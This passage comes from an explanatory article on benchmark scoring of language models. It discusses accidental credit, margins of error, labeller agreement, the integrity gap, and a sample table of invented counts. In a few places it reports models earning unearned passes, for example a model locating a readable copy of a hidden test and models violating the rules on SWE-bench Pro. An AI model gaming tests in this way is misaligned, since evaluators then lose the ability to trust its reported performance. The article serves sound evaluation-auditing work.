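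An accidental mention would also be an unearned pass but not a violation, because the error is in the scoring and can occur without any intent by the model. Luo and colleagues call the unearned share of all passes the integrity gap. It is similar to the false share of credit, but it also includes passes that reach the right result by an inadmissible method. They review only passes, so their audit can lower a score but cannot raise it.

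They also found that a repair can close one route to undeserved credit and leave another open. In one software task, a repair blocked access to a hidden test through the version history, but a readable copy remained elsewhere, and the model found it in one of seven new attempts. A repaired scorer can fail similarly, as the last-box rule does when a response ends with a conversion into minutes. Evaluators should therefore test a new rule on fresh responses as well as on the ones that exposed the fault.

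### A margin of error or a separate count

EasyMath's margin of 1 to 2 points around the raw score costs almost nothing and keeps new scores comparable with old ones.

A separate count of accidental mentions also leaves the raw score unchanged and shows which models benefit from them. Readers can then apply their own standard for what deserves credit. For example, they might disagree about whether to accept a response that worked out the right answer but reached its token limit before giving a final answer.

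A margin of error is suitable for random errors, such as the variation between runs. In Karki and colleagues' tests, that variation had a standard deviation of 0.30 points for Gemma-3-4B and 1.71 for SmolLM2-135M. But accidental credit only raises scores, and it biases the comparison if it raises some models' scores more than others'.

When a scorer credits one model's wrong responses more often than another's, a larger test makes the false difference between their scores more convincing. Suppose two models each solve 70 per cent of problems, but the scorer credits 1 per cent of the first model's wrong responses and 12 per cent of the second's. Their scores will be 70.3 and 73.6 per cent. On 370 questions, the 3.3-point difference is about one standard error, so a careful reader would ignore it. On 10,000 questions, it is about five standard errors and would look like firm evidence that the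 second model is better.

A fixed margin can also become outdated. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Luo and colleagues found violations in 24 per cent of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The rate then fell to 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. The test conditions weren't identical, and deliberate exploitation differs from an accidental mention, but no single margin would have suited all three models.

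Even if nobody can read the responses, saying that a score may be "up to 2 points too high" would be better than giving a margin in both directions, as long as there is evidence for the 2 points.

The main practical objection to a separate count of accidental matches is the time it takes. Scoring the responses under two rules reduces that time, because people can concentrate on the responses where the rules disagree. If the rules disagree on 95 of 1,000 responses and each takes a minute to check, checking them takes about an hour and a half, compared with 17 hours for all 1,000. Judging the reasoning takes much longer.

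Labellers may also disagree. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 attempts as legitimate or unearned and agreed on 34 of them, or 87 per cent. But both used one label for most attempts, and the same one, so they would have agreed on about 83 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.25. The same labeller chose "unearned" in all five disputed cases, so the two labellers' estimates of the unearned share differed by 13 percentage points.

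Disagreement of that size would make a separate count of unsupported answers less reliable than it looks. Accidental mentions should be easier to label, because the labeller only has to find the final answer and compare it with the reference answer. A sensible precaution is to have two people label some of the same responses and publish the number of disputed cases.

### A sample report

The table classifies 1,000 responses from one model. The counts are invented. "Yes" means that the rule credits the response, except in the last column, where it means that the final answer is right.

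| Type of response | Count | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the marked place, valid reasoning | 560 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right answer in the marked place, invalid reasoning | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right number in the marked place, wrong unit | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right answer outside the marked place, valid reasoning | 45 | No | Yes | Yes |
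| Right answer in words, valid reasoning | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong final answer, right one mentioned elsewhere | 38 | No | Yes | No |
| No final answer, right one mentioned | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| No final answer, right one absent | 15 | No | No | No |
| Wrong final answer, right one absent | 290 | No | No | No |
| **Total marked "Yes"** | | **594** | **689** | **641** |

The strict score is 59.4 per cent, the lenient score 68.9 and the audited score 64.1. If the standard also requires valid reasoning, the audited score is 61.1 per cent. The 50 accidental mentions contribute 5 percentage points to the lenient score.

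EasyMath's adjustment would reduce the lenient score only to 67.6 per cent. A margin of 2 points around the lenient score would run from 66.9 to 70.9 per cent and would not include the audited score.

The counts also matter when comparing models. If a second model had the same lenient score as the first, but with 40 more right answers and only 10 accidental mentions, its audited score would be 68.1 per cent, 4 points higher than the first model's.

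People can get close to the audited score by reading only the 95 of the 1,000 responses on which the rules disagree. This would find the 45 right answers outside the marked place and give a score of 63.9 per cent. The remaining 0.2 points come from the 4 wrong units and the 6 answers in words, which both rules misjudge. To find those errors and the 30 unsupported correct answers, people also have to read responses on which the rules agree. A sample gives only a rough estimate of rare errors. If 100 of the 594 responses that passed the strict rule contained no wrong units, as many as 3 per cent of the 594, or about 18 responses, could still have one.

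Gupta and Joshi recommend a similar reporting protocol for studies that train models on a scorer's verdicts, but most of it applies to benchmarks too. They recommend reporting the scorer's name, version and extraction settings, any limit on its output, and the share of invalid responses. They also recommend reporting separate false-positive and false-negative rates, measured on the tested model's own responses, and releasing the scorer's verdicts. Nordfors goes further and publishes all the raw GPQA responses, so anyone can score them under another rule.

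The sample table provides the error rates that Gupta and Joshi ask for. The lenient rule accepts 54 of 359 wrong responses (15.0 per cent) and rejects 6 of 641 right ones (0.9 per cent). The strict rule accepts 1.1 per cent of the wrong responses and rejects 8.0 per cent of the right ones. These rates don't distinguish accidental mentions from wrong units, which need different fixes. They also depend on what counts as a right response. If valid reasoning is required, the 30 unsupported correct answers become false positives, raising the strict rule's false-positive rate from 1.1 to 8.7 per cent.

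Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the integrity gap alongside the score. If a correct answer with invalid reasoning counts as unearned, the gap in the sample is 84 of 689 passes (12.2 per cent) under the lenient rule and 34 of 594 (5.7 per cent) under the strict one. But the gap doesn't include right answers that the scorer rejected, so removing the 34 unearned passes from the strict score would leave 56.0 per cent, 5.1 points below the audited score for the same standard.
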